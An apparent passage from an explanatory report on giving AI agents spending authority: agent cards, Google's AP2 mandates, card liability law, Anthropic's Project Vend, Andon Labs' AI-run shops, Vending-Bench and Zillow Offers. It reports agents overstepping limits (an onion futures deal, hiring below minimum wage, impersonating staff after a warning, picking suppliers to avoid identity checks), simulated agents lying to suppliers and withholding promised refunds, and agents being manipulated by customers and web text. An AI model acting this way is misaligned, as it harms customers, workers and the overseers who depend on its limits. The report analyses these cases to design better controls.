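There is little public evidence on how well agent cards work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* repeats Ramp's claims that purchases outside company policy fell 62% over two years among companies using its agents for expense management, and that its policy agent screens transactions with 99% accuracy. Both figures are for agents that check spending rather than make purchases. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of transactions break the rules. If 1% do, a program that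 approved everything would be 99% accurate.

### Mercury's reusable card

Mercury, which offers business accounts and cards through partner banks, launched an agent card in August 2026. Mercury's *Agent cards*, a help page for customers, explains that a person must create the card in Mercury's app and set a daily, weekly or monthly limit. The agent can then retrieve the card number, expiry date and security code whenever it needs them. It cannot raise the limit, unfreeze the card, create another agent card, or read the number of any card the company has not given it.

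Mercury's cumulative spending limit is set by a person, so it restrains the agent more directly than the amount on Ramp's single-use number. But Mercury's card number keeps working after the purchase. Once the agent retrieves the number, it passes into the AI platform the company uses, and Mercury no longer controls how it is stored. A thief who finds the number can keep spending until the card reaches its limit or someone freezes it.

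The period of a card's spending limit matters as much as the amount. A limit of $100 a day and a limit of $3,000 a month allow about the same spending per month. But if a thief or a faulty agent goes unnoticed for three days, the company loses at most $300 with the daily limit and up to $3,000 with the monthly one. The daily limit also blocks a legitimate $400 purchase, so a company that needs to make both small and large purchases may do better with two cards.

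PYMNTS reports that companies can limit Mercury's card to certain sellers and categories, but on its help page Mercury describes only limits on the amount spent and promises more detailed controls later. A company that needs to restrict purchases to approved suppliers should check that this control exists before relying on it.

| | Ramp | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the card number | Ramp, at the agent's request | A person, in the app |
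| How long it works | One authorization or 12 hours | Until someone freezes or cancels it |
| Limit on the total | The fund's limit | Daily, weekly or monthly limit |
| Limit on sellers | One seller per number, plus blocked categories | None on the help page |
| Subscriptions | Not supported | Supported |

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

The seller and the bank can see from a card payment that someone used a valid card, but not what the cardholder asked the agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that information. In AP2, a "mandate" is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorized, which is narrower than the word's meaning in a company's delegation policy.

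AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the company that supplies the payment credential (often a bank or wallet provider), the seller's payment processor and, in some cases, the card network. Either kind can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorizing one particular purchase.

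| Mandate | What it records | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items, quantities and sellers | To the seller: the user allowed purchases of this kind |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The final order, with the seller's signature | To the seller: the agent was authorized to place this order |
| Open Payment Mandate | Conditions such as an amount range, a budget, payees and dates | To the bank and processor: the user set these limits |
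| Closed Payment Mandate | The amount, the payee and the card for one order | To the bank and processor: this payment belongs to this order |

Suppose an employee wants 20 toner cartridges from either of two sellers for no more than $1,200 in total. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the employee approves them on a screen controlled by ordinary software, so the agent cannot alter what the employee sees. A day later, while the employee is away, the agent finds the cartridges for $1,100, and the seller signs the order. The agent then signs closed mandates for that order with its own digital key, which is named in the open mandates.

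The bank checks the payee and the amount before it releases a payment credential, and the seller checks the items before it completes the sale. Each mandate contains a code computed from the signed order, so the check fails if anyone attaches the payment to a different order. If the seller is unsure whether an order meets the conditions, it can require the employee to return and confirm the purchase.

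Separating goods from money also lets the seller check an order without seeing the budget in the Payment Mandate. This is useful because some agents in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues revealed their budgets and then overpaid. However, an agent that knows the budget can still reveal it in conversation.

AP2 can also express several of the limits in a delegation policy. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a list of allowed payees, a limit on how often the agent may buy, and a cumulative budget cap. Under AP2, agents should not use one open mandate for several overlapping purchases. Banks and processors may reject such duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so a company should ask its bank whether it does.

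By late 2026, AP2 was a published specification with working sample code but not yet a finished standard. Google's donation of the protocol was announced on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as the starting point for its own specifications. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group, according to the FIDO Alliance. Version 0.2 of AP2 added purchases with no human present. Standardization was still under way in late August, according to AP2's documentation.

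Sellers can also decline to use AP2. *AP2 Mandates*, part of the Universal Commerce Protocol for orders between agents and shops, makes AP2 an optional extension that works only if both sides support it. An agent card such as Mercury's works with far more sellers today because it is valid wherever Mastercard is accepted online.

### What transaction checks miss

Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that payment systems verify individual transactions, while companies need to govern their combined effect. Ten purchases that are each permitted can together leave a company dependent on one supplier or tied to overlapping contracts. A payment can also pass every check even when someone has manipulated the agent's choice.

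An agent can stay within its spending limits and still make a company dependent on one supplier. Suppose an agent has a limit of $500 per purchase, a cap of $5,000 a month and a list of ten approved suppliers. Each month it makes ten purchases of $400, all from the same supplier because that one is always slightly cheaper. The total is $4,000, so the card allows every payment. After a year, the company may have lost its discounts and contacts with other suppliers. A shorter supplier list would make the problem worse. A separate cap of $2,000 a month for each supplier would block the sixth purchase.

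A company can use existing tools to cap an agent's total payments to one supplier. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes cards that let a business's own software approve or decline each payment in real time, based on details about the seller. That software could add up past payments to the same supplier before approving a new one.

Overlapping contracts are hard to catch with card controls. Suppose agents in three departments each sign a one-year contract for the same kind of transcription service at $100 a month. The card issuer sees three payments of $100, but the company has committed to paying $3,600 over the year. A monthly cap in the thousands will not stop this, and a supplier list will stop it only if it allows one supplier for each service. Ramp's single-use card number would block the second month's payment, but the company might still owe the money. To catch overlaps, someone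 has to check each new contract against the existing ones before the agent signs.

Manipulation usually works through what the agent reads. Text on a web page may lead the agent to choose a worse product or accept a higher price, and the agent then makes a valid payment. Thoughtworks reports that researchers testing AP2 were able to manipulate the information behind a purchase. AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent such attacks, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its signed conditions limit how bad the result can be, but they don't ensure that the agent chooses well.

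| Problem | Would a cumulative cap catch it? | Would a supplier list catch it? | More specific control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one supplier | No | No | A cap for each supplier |
| Overlapping contracts | Only if the payments are large | Only with one supplier per service | A check against existing contracts |
| Manipulation in favor of an unknown seller | No, but it limits the loss | Yes | Approval of new suppliers |
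| Manipulation in favor of a bad product from an approved seller | No, but it limits the loss | No | A product list with maximum prices |

Companies can use the third control and still buy from new suppliers. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a payment system for agents that sends the first payment to any new recipient to a person for approval, along with any payment that fails checks on amount, time or budget. Wang hypothesizes, but has not shown, that the system can block at least 90% of unauthorized payments while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. At a 5% rate, 1,000 legitimate purchases would lead to 50 interruptions, which would cost $2,000 to review at $40 each. Wang also acknowledges that the limits fail if the agent can bypass the checks and reach the signing software directly.

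Thoughtworks is right that companies cannot use card controls to judge a contract. Its point about supplier dependence is weaker, because software can easily count payments to each supplier. Employees with company cards also sign up for duplicate subscriptions, although agents can do it faster. Thoughtworks suggests starting with services such as computing or data, where each purchase is small and the budget is fixed, and adding checks for new suppliers and long contracts rather than requiring human approval of every purchase.

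### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

If an agent spends $1,200 on toner cartridges that don't fit the company's printers, the company usually has to pay, because the seller delivered what the agent ordered. Its best hope is the seller's returns policy. Mercury tells customers that they are responsible for how their agent uses the card, just as a company is responsible for an employee's purchases on a corporate card.

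In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z define unauthorized use of a credit card as use by a person other than the cardholder who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Actual authority comes from the company's instructions. Implied authority covers what the task reasonably requires, such as paying for delivery. Apparent authority exists when the company's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the user may buy. A company that gives an agent a working card will struggle to show that all three were absent.

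A company may have to pay for purchases that break a limit only the card's user knew about. In Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems (1991), a company had let a pilot use its fuel card, and he charged about $89,000 to it for charter flights. The company argued that he had no permission to buy fuel for those flights, but a federal appeals court held it liable because giving him the card had led fuel sellers to believe he could use it. The case involved a human user, so it doesn't settle how courts will treat an AI agent. But sellers can't see an agent's written instructions either, which is another reason to put the limit on the card.

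Company payment cards have only some of the legal protections that consumer cards have. The Truth in Lending Act's $50 limit on liability for unauthorized use covers business credit cards, but a company that gives cards from one issuer to ten or more employees can agree to different terms with that issuer. Agents are not employees, so it is unclear whether their cards count toward the ten. The Act's process for disputing billing errors doesn't cover business credit. Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers such as debit card payments, protects only consumer accounts. FBT Gibbons argues that even a consumer may be unprotected under Regulation E if an agent buys the wrong filter at double the price, because the consumer authorized the agent's access.

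Businesses therefore depend largely on their card agreement and on chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment under the card network's rules. Chargebacks can help if the seller sends the wrong cartridges or none at all. Mercury says that agent card purchases keep their normal dispute rights and that it treats theft of the card details by an outsider as fraud, but it does not count the customer's own agent as an outsider. A company whose agent fell for a misleading web page would probably have to argue that the seller misdescribed the goods.

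Visa added rules for agents in 2026. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates the framework to April 18. According to *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish, the rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". They also require defined payment instructions and that order confirmations be kept for 120 days. TinyFish found no dispute category specific to agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. FBT Gibbons reports that Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, so its existing rules have to cover them.

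American Express has promised to go further by covering mistaken purchases made through registered agents, TechRound reported in May 2026. The value of this cover to a business depends on which agents can register and what counts as a mistake. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports the company's warning that the industry has largely failed to settle who is liable for agents' purchases. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services and benefits from such warnings, but Visa's consulting arm also says that purchases with no human present need new liability frameworks.

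A company can lose even these protections, depending on how it pays. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 payments settle at once and give the buyer no right to a chargeback. Relying on card controls can also leave the buyer unprotected, though the risk is smaller. In its terms for business payment controls, Visa disclaims liability, as far as the law allows, if the controls fail to block a transaction. If they fail to block a $5,000 purchase, the company may therefore have to recover the money from the seller or the card issuer.

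AP2's signed mandates could make some disputes easier to resolve. If the employee authorized 20 cartridges and the seller accepted an order for 200, the records would show that the seller should have rejected it. If the employee authorized the wrong model, the same records would help the seller. AP2 leaves the dispute process to others, and its mandates don't record why the agent chose one product over another. A company that wants to claim against the agent's supplier should keep the original instructions, the pages the agent read and the options it compared. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence because, as Thoughtworks notes, it may not reflect what caused the decision.

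## Shops run by AI agents

Walmart's negotiation software and the agent payment cards each let software make one kind of decision. Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models, has helped set up small shops where an agent chooses the stock, sets the prices, deals with customers and, in the later shops, hires staff. The approval rules became looser from one shop to the next, so comparing the shops gives a rough idea of how useful each rule was.

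These experiments give only a rough idea of how well agents run shops, because each happened once, with no similar shop under a human manager for comparison. Publicity is also part of their purpose. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Andon Labs' main business is testing models for AI companies before release, and *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls the company's San Francisco shop a stunt. One well-documented failure proves that such a failure can happen, but one shop can't show how often agents fail or whether a person with the same budget would have done better. Published stories also probably contain too many funny failures, because those attract the most attention.

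### How Anthropic's office shop lost money

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, the agent (nicknamed Claudius) decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero. Employees of Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, which the agent did not know.

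The agent could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a person. This prevented runaway spending, but much of the shop's loss came when the agent sold the goods. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's sharpest loss came from a large batch of cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. A person handling the order for a cube can see that it costs, say, $80, but not that the agent has promised it to a customer for $60.

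Discounts did similar damage. The agent offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On a $3 drink that cost the shop $2, the discount would cut the profit from $1 to 25 cents. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent said it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. It also gave away goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

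An approver would have had no chance to correct some of the agent's other mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. Approvers review only what an agent proposes, so they can't recover a sale it never tries to make. For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. A spending limit wouldn't have stopped that message because it involved no spending, but it could have diverted all of the shop's income.

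### An AI approver for AI decisions

In a second report, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic describes replacing the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, giving the shop's agent, Claudius, better tools, and adding a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as the shop's "CEO". The CEO agent set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no price could have a margin below 50%. A person still handled every purchase, so the CEO agent mainly affected what the shop charged customers and gave back to them.

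After the CEO agent started, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the agent granted about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it refused more than 100. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite the CEO agent.

The refusals alone probably can't explain the fall in discounts, because they affected only about one request in nine. Claudius may have proposed fewer discounts because of the new instructions. Anthropic also says its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Some of the rise in refunds may be due to growth, since the business added machines in New York and London and the published figures are not per sale.

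Even so, replacing discounts with refunds was a bad trade. Suppose a shop grants 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $20, at a total cost of $400. If discounts fall by 80% and refunds triple, it grants 20 discounts and 30 refunds, at a total cost of $640. A manager who watched only the discounts would think the approver was working well. The company should add up all concessions, whatever the agent calls them, and cap the total.

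Anthropic attributes the CEO agent's weakness to both agents running on the same underlying model and having many of the same blind spots. It suspects that training models to be helpful makes them treat customers as a friend would. A complaint that persuades the first agent to offer a credit is therefore likely to persuade the second too.

Suppose the shop agent proposes 100 concessions that it should refuse. An approver that misses 20% of errors, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the shop agent's, would let 20 through. But if 75 of the 100 come from a weakness the two agents share, the approver misses all 75, plus 20% of the other 25, and lets 80 through. It then catches 20% of the errors instead of 80%, although it may still write a convincing reason for each decision.

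A weak AI approver can still be worth having because it is cheap. If 2% of transactions contain errors and each error loses half the transaction's value, as in the first section, a check that costs 10 cents and catches 20% of errors pays for itself on any transaction above $50. But it does not justify removing the human approver. It reduces the error rate only from 2% to 1.6%, so a $40 human review is still worthwhile on transactions above $6,250, compared with $5,000 without the AI check.

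Using a different model as the approver and giving it different information should both help. An approver that sees the item's cost and the total already conceded that week, but not the customer's story, is harder to persuade. Anthropic could test this by showing the same few hundred past requests to the original model, a different model and a person who doesn't know what the others decided.

During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, which was Claudius's approver, a staff member persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius then confused naming the CEO with choosing one and announced that an employee called Mihir would be CEO. Anthropic's staff had to restore the CEO agent. If an agent can decide from a conversation who its approver is, anyone who can talk to it can become the approver. The list of approvers therefore belongs in a system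 that the agent cannot change.

### Why procedures and cost data helped more

Anthropic rates required procedures for the agent among its most useful changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before it replied. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what the shop had paid for each item, and the agent could now collect a customer's payment before ordering.

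These changes take effect before the approval step. An agent that can see that a cube costs $80 is less likely to propose selling it for $60, which leaves fewer bad prices for an approver to catch. Payment in advance removes the risk of nonpayment, so no one has to judge whether the customer is honest. A company can also use the cost data to set a hard limit by having the checkout refuse any price less than, for instance, 10% above cost. The CEO agent's 50% rule was a soft limit because it was only a message to another agent.

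Dividing the work helped too. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit. Clothius had its own tools and type of product, whereas the CEO agent judged the same requests as Claudius with much the same abilities.

By the end of the second phase, loss-making weeks had largely stopped. Anthropic made these changes at about the same time as it upgraded the model, so its ranking of them is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. The ranking does fit what is known about the first phase, when the agent often lacked basic facts such as the cost of a cube.

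The improved shop was still easy to exploit. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test both the old and the new setup, and the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Reporters looking for a story are unusually determined customers, but any shop open to the public will have some customers like them.

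### Onions and a security guard

Two episodes from the second phase involved acts nobody had authorized. In the first, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The CEO agent was enthusiastic and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions himself, and the two sides would settle the difference between the January price and the contract price. If onions cost $0.80 a pound in January, the shop would pay him $60, and if they cost $0.50, he would pay the shop $60.

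The shop would have been betting on the price of onions, which it had no need to buy or sell. A 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans this kind of contract, and the agents dropped the plan after another employee told them about the ban. The contract was for $260, well below the approval thresholds in most companies' policies, and a list of forbidden acts for a snack shop would be unlikely to mention onion futures. A list of permitted acts works better here. If the agents may only buy goods for stock and sell them at the checkout, they can rule out a contract to settle price differences without knowing the law.

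In the second episode, an employee reported that people were taking items without paying. Claudius tried to recruit the employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that the CEO would have to approve the job anyway, but the CEO agent had already proved a weak safeguard in the onion episode.

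In both cases a colleague happened to read the conversation and knew the relevant rule. The office was full of AI researchers who found the vending machine entertaining, so the agent got more supervision than most companies can count on. Companies can instead deny an agent access to the payroll system and the power to sign contracts. The agent can then still make a foolish offer but can't carry it out, although a written offer may still cause a dispute.

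### What the agents in San Francisco and Stockholm decided

Andon Labs removed most of these restrictions in 2026. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April and sells books, candles, prints, games and branded goods.

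Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and brand. It also commissioned a mural, hired the staff, bargained with suppliers and bought the shop's internet service. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told NBC News that the agent had "full financial autonomy" up to a cap of about $100,000. The cap equaled the whole budget, so it limited the total loss but would have let Luna spend everything on one bad order. Petersson's description does not make clear whether the card enforced the cap or Luna was only instructed to stay within it.

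Andon Labs, rather than its AI agent Luna, signed the shop's lease, which was the largest commitment, and obtained the permits. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over three years. Andon Labs staff also handle personnel matters, such as arranging workers' pay when Luna cancels a shift. When Luna scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours, it changed the schedule after a discussion with the team.

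In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under the shop's name, Andon Market's agent says it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when it meets broken tools, missing capabilities or strategic uncertainty. This is a weak escalation rule because an agent that doesn't recognize its own uncertainty will not ask. The post is the agent's own account, written after a reader asked for logs of which decisions people made.

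Andon Café opened in Stockholm the same month. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. According to the Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), Andon Labs told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged electricity, internet and food permits, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for baristas.

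| Decision | Project Vend | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Agent proposes, a person buys | Agent, by card, within about $100,000 | Agent, within about $21,000 |
| Prices | Agent, later with an AI approver | Agent | Agent |
| Large contracts | None authorized | People signed the lease | Agent signed for electricity |
| Hiring | Not authorized | Agent chooses, Andon Labs employs | Agent chooses |
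| Dismissal | Not applicable | Agent recommends, people decide | No reported case |

The workers in San Francisco are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. The company said that "for now" nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone (Fortune, 2026). In Stockholm, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the news agency AFP that Mona had offered good pay and that the team would have intervened if it had not (Nova News, *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*). People therefore kept a veto over the pay the agent offered.

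The agent in Stockholm also faced an unplanned limit because many Swedish companies and agencies require BankID, a digital identity that belongs to a person. People completed the steps where BankID was unavoidable, such as registering the business. Elsewhere, Mona chose suppliers that didn't ask for it, according to tportal's Croatian report *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices because the supplier didn't require BankID.

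A company that adds a hard limit should therefore check what the agent does instead. If buying from approved suppliers requires a manager's signature and buying from others doesn't, an agent under pressure to finish the task may start using the others. The café's three-year electricity contract also belongs on the list of actions that need approval by type, since the café could close long before the contract ends.

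Mona also used the names of Andon Labs employees when it wrote to officials about an alcohol license, apparently because it expected officials to take a human name more seriously. After staff told it to stop, it used another employee's name. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* gives the same account. The warning was another soft limit, which the agent could ignore. An email system that lets the agent send messages only from its own address, with a fixed signature, would at least make impersonation harder.

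One barista told AFP that the agent sent messages at all hours of the night, lost track of his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Asking staff to pay also weakens the employer's spending controls, because a card limit does not count money that employees spend on the company's behalf. The agent could use up its budget and keep buying.

### Gloves, napkins and lost memory

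Mona's best-known orders were for 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), Hanna Petersson suggested that the cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. She explained that once the record of an old order drops out of this window, the agent has no memory of placing it.

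Suppose a café uses one box of gloves a month and the agent's record of an order disappears after a week. When a barista mentions gloves, the agent finds no recent order and buys a box. This happens every week, so after four weeks the café has bought four boxes and used one. Each order looks sensible given the information the agent has, and each would fall within a $500 limit. Project Vend's agent also could not fit its full history in its context window, so it had a note-taking tool, but notes help only if the agent writes them and looks them up.

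The better remedy is to keep the count outside the agent. An ordering system can add the stock on the shelf to the goods on order and refuse any order that would bring the total above, say, two months' use, but it needs a realistic estimate of use. At 65 customers a day and one napkin each, 6,000 napkins would last about three months, a large but not unreasonable order for a small café. At ten customers a day, they would last 20 months.

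The agent made some of the odd purchases because it lacked knowledge of the kitchen and the menu, which a longer memory would not have supplied. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff expected them to explode. It also bought about 50 pounds of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones in sandwiches. Letting a barista confirm the first order of any new ingredient would have taken little effort and stopped both purchases.

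### Sales, losses and conflicting reports

By May 2026, the café had sold a little over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The Associated Press reports that much of the money went on one-time setup costs. Landymore blames needless supplies for using more than three quarters of the budget, but napkins and gloves are cheap, so the Associated Press's explanation is more convincing. It is unclear whether the café's income went back into the budget. If it did, total spending was closer to $22,000 than $16,000.

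Reports of the number of customers differ, probably because it fell after the opening. AFP counted 50 to 80 a day soon after the café opened, while *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), written in November, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. AFP's count fits the early sales. The café opened on April 18 (Business Today, 2026), so $5,700 in sales by about May 12 comes to roughly $240 a day, or $3 to $5 for each of 50 to 80 customers, which is a believable amount for a coffee. The early visitors were curious about the experiment, and most of them evidently did not become regulars.

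With fewer than ten purchases a day at $5 each, the café takes in less than $50 a day. Tuutti reports that on many days the fees for running the AI model alone matched or exceeded the café's revenue. The café also has to pay for rent, ingredients and the baristas' wages. A human manager would cost far more than the model, but with so few customers the café would lose money either way.

Reports conflict on whether Andon Market makes a profit. Co-founder Axel Backlund said in ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that the agent was "making a profit". Bloomberg's April report put the shop's losses at about $13,000. In August, Bernama (2026), citing Business Insider, reported sales but no profit so far. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.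 The reports of losses are more credible because they are specific, agree with each other and run against the founders' interest. Backlund may have meant that the shop sold goods for more than it paid for them.

Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes $250 of that. If the two full-time workers that Fortune mentions earned $20 an hour, their wages would take about another $230. That would leave $20 a day for stock and everything else, so the $500 makes sense only as income after paying for the goods. If the goods cost half their selling price, the shop needs sales of about $1,000 a day. Early on, Luna predicted a profit within three months. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders said this was unlikely.

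### The dismissal of August 2026

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, the first firing by an AI boss that the company knew of. According to the logs that Stan describes, however, Andon Labs asked Luna to look up its own attendance rules and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna only recommended ending the contract, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

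According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, the agent, Luna, first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. Barmann's impression that the humans led the agent to its decision seems fair, since Luna made its recommendation under close direction and its employer made the final decision.

Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged training for months without applying the lateness rule in its own handbook, which it had written before hiring the worker. According to TechFeed, a Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days were supposed to lead to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. But the handbook had dropped out of the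 agent's working memory. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

The scheduling system could have had an escalation rule that notified a named person after the third late arrival. This rule would have worked whether or not the agent remembered the handbook. It would also have been fairer to the employee, who might have changed their habits after a clear early warning. An approval rule could not have helped, because the agent proposed nothing to approve.

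After the dismissal, the agent was too quick to recommend a replacement, who had missed the first scheduled interview and may not have been qualified. Lukas Petersson argues that the agent was no harsher than a person, because a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. That may be true of this worker, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs stressing that this was a single event. One dismissal after heavy prompting can't show how an agent would treat a hundred employees, or whether it would apply the same standard to each.

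### Vending-Bench and the instruction to make money

Andon Labs can repeat its tests more easily in simulation than in a real shop. Its Vending-Bench puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business. The model sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and sometimes competes against other models. The company runs the test hundreds of times, so the results are better for comparing models than those from a single shop.

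Good scores in the simulation did not guarantee success in a real shop. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that leading models of 2025 earned thousands of dollars on average in the simulation, compared with $844 for a human baseline. That same year, Claudius lost money selling from a real fridge. Colleagues who kept asking for discounts and inventing votes were probably harder to deal with than simulated customers.

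In a later round, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the competitive version, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. GPT-5.5 won without deception, while the Opus models lied and sought power. The Associated Press reports that an agent in the simulation promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal.

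Both tricks raise the score if the score is the account balance. An agent that withholds a $3 refund ends the day $3 richer, and the simulation may never charge it for the customer's complaint or the lost business. A real company would bear those costs, and possibly legal ones. GPT-5.5's win is encouraging because it suggests a model doesn't have to deceive people to do well.

Claudius was also instructed to make a profit, but it gave customers too much, whereas the simulated agents cheated them. An instruction to make money evidently doesn't determine how an agent will treat people, so the mandate has to cover conduct as well as spending, including what the agent may tell a supplier about rival offers and when a customer is entitled to a refund.

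Spending limits don't stop an agent from promising a refund and never paying it, because an unpaid refund creates no transaction for the payment system to block. A company can solve this problem by not letting the agent promise refunds. The agent instead submits the refund to the payment system, and the customer receives a confirmation only after the system has sent the money.

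## Zillow's automated home buying

The shops that Andon Labs set up could lose only their budgets of tens of thousands of dollars. Zillow, an American property website, lost $881 million in 2021 on Zillow Offers, a division that bought and resold houses with the help of a pricing model. Zillow Offers relied on an automated system rather than an AI agent, and a person still inspected each house. But as a public company, Zillow had to publish its results, which show what can happen when thousands of purchases share the same mistake.

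### How Zillow Offers set its prices

Zillow began buying homes in 2018. Companies in this business, known as iBuyers, offer an owner quick cash, make light repairs and resell the house within months. The owner pays a fee to avoid viewings and a long wait.

At first, owners filled in a questionnaire, sometimes sent photos, and waited several days for an initial offer, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. On February 25, 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that its Zestimate would become the initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. The Zestimate is an automated estimate of a home's value that Zillow had published on its website since 2006. Owners of eligible homes could now see an offer before anyone at Zillow had looked at the house. Claims Journal's *Zillow’s Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) put the number of eligible properties at more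 than 500,000.

People still made part of the decision. After the owner accepted an offer, Zillow sent an inspector and could still adjust the price (The Real Deal, 2021). An inspection can reveal a leaking roof or a missing bedroom, but not what houses in Phoenix will sell for in five months, so it gave Zillow almost no protection against a bad forecast. It is unclear from the announcement how far Zillow's staff could overrule the model for reasons other than the condition of the house.

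The Zestimate's published accuracy was also a poor guide to this risk. GeekWire (2021) gave its median error as 1.9% for homes on the market, or $7,600 on a $400,000 house. But according to Fortune (2022), Zillow said most of the houses it bought were not yet listed for sale. The estimate is probably less accurate for those houses because it can't draw on an asking price. It also estimates a house's current value, whereas an iBuyer's profit depends on the later sale price.

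### How the forecasts failed

On its earnings call of November 2, 2021, Zillow (2021) told investors that its home-buying business depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead. It aimed to keep its average return within two percentage points of breaking even, which is a gain or loss of up to $8,000 on a $400,000 house, about the average price Zillow received in late 2021. In the second quarter, it made 5.76%, or about $23,000 on such a house. By November, it expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter, or $20,000 to $28,000.

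Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, explained on the call that house prices had risen faster than forecast early in the year and then kept rising, but much more slowly. Suppose a company buys a house for $400,000, has $24,000 in costs, and expects to break even by reselling it for $424,000. If price growth slows and the house sells for $404,000, the company loses $20,000 even though the house gained value.

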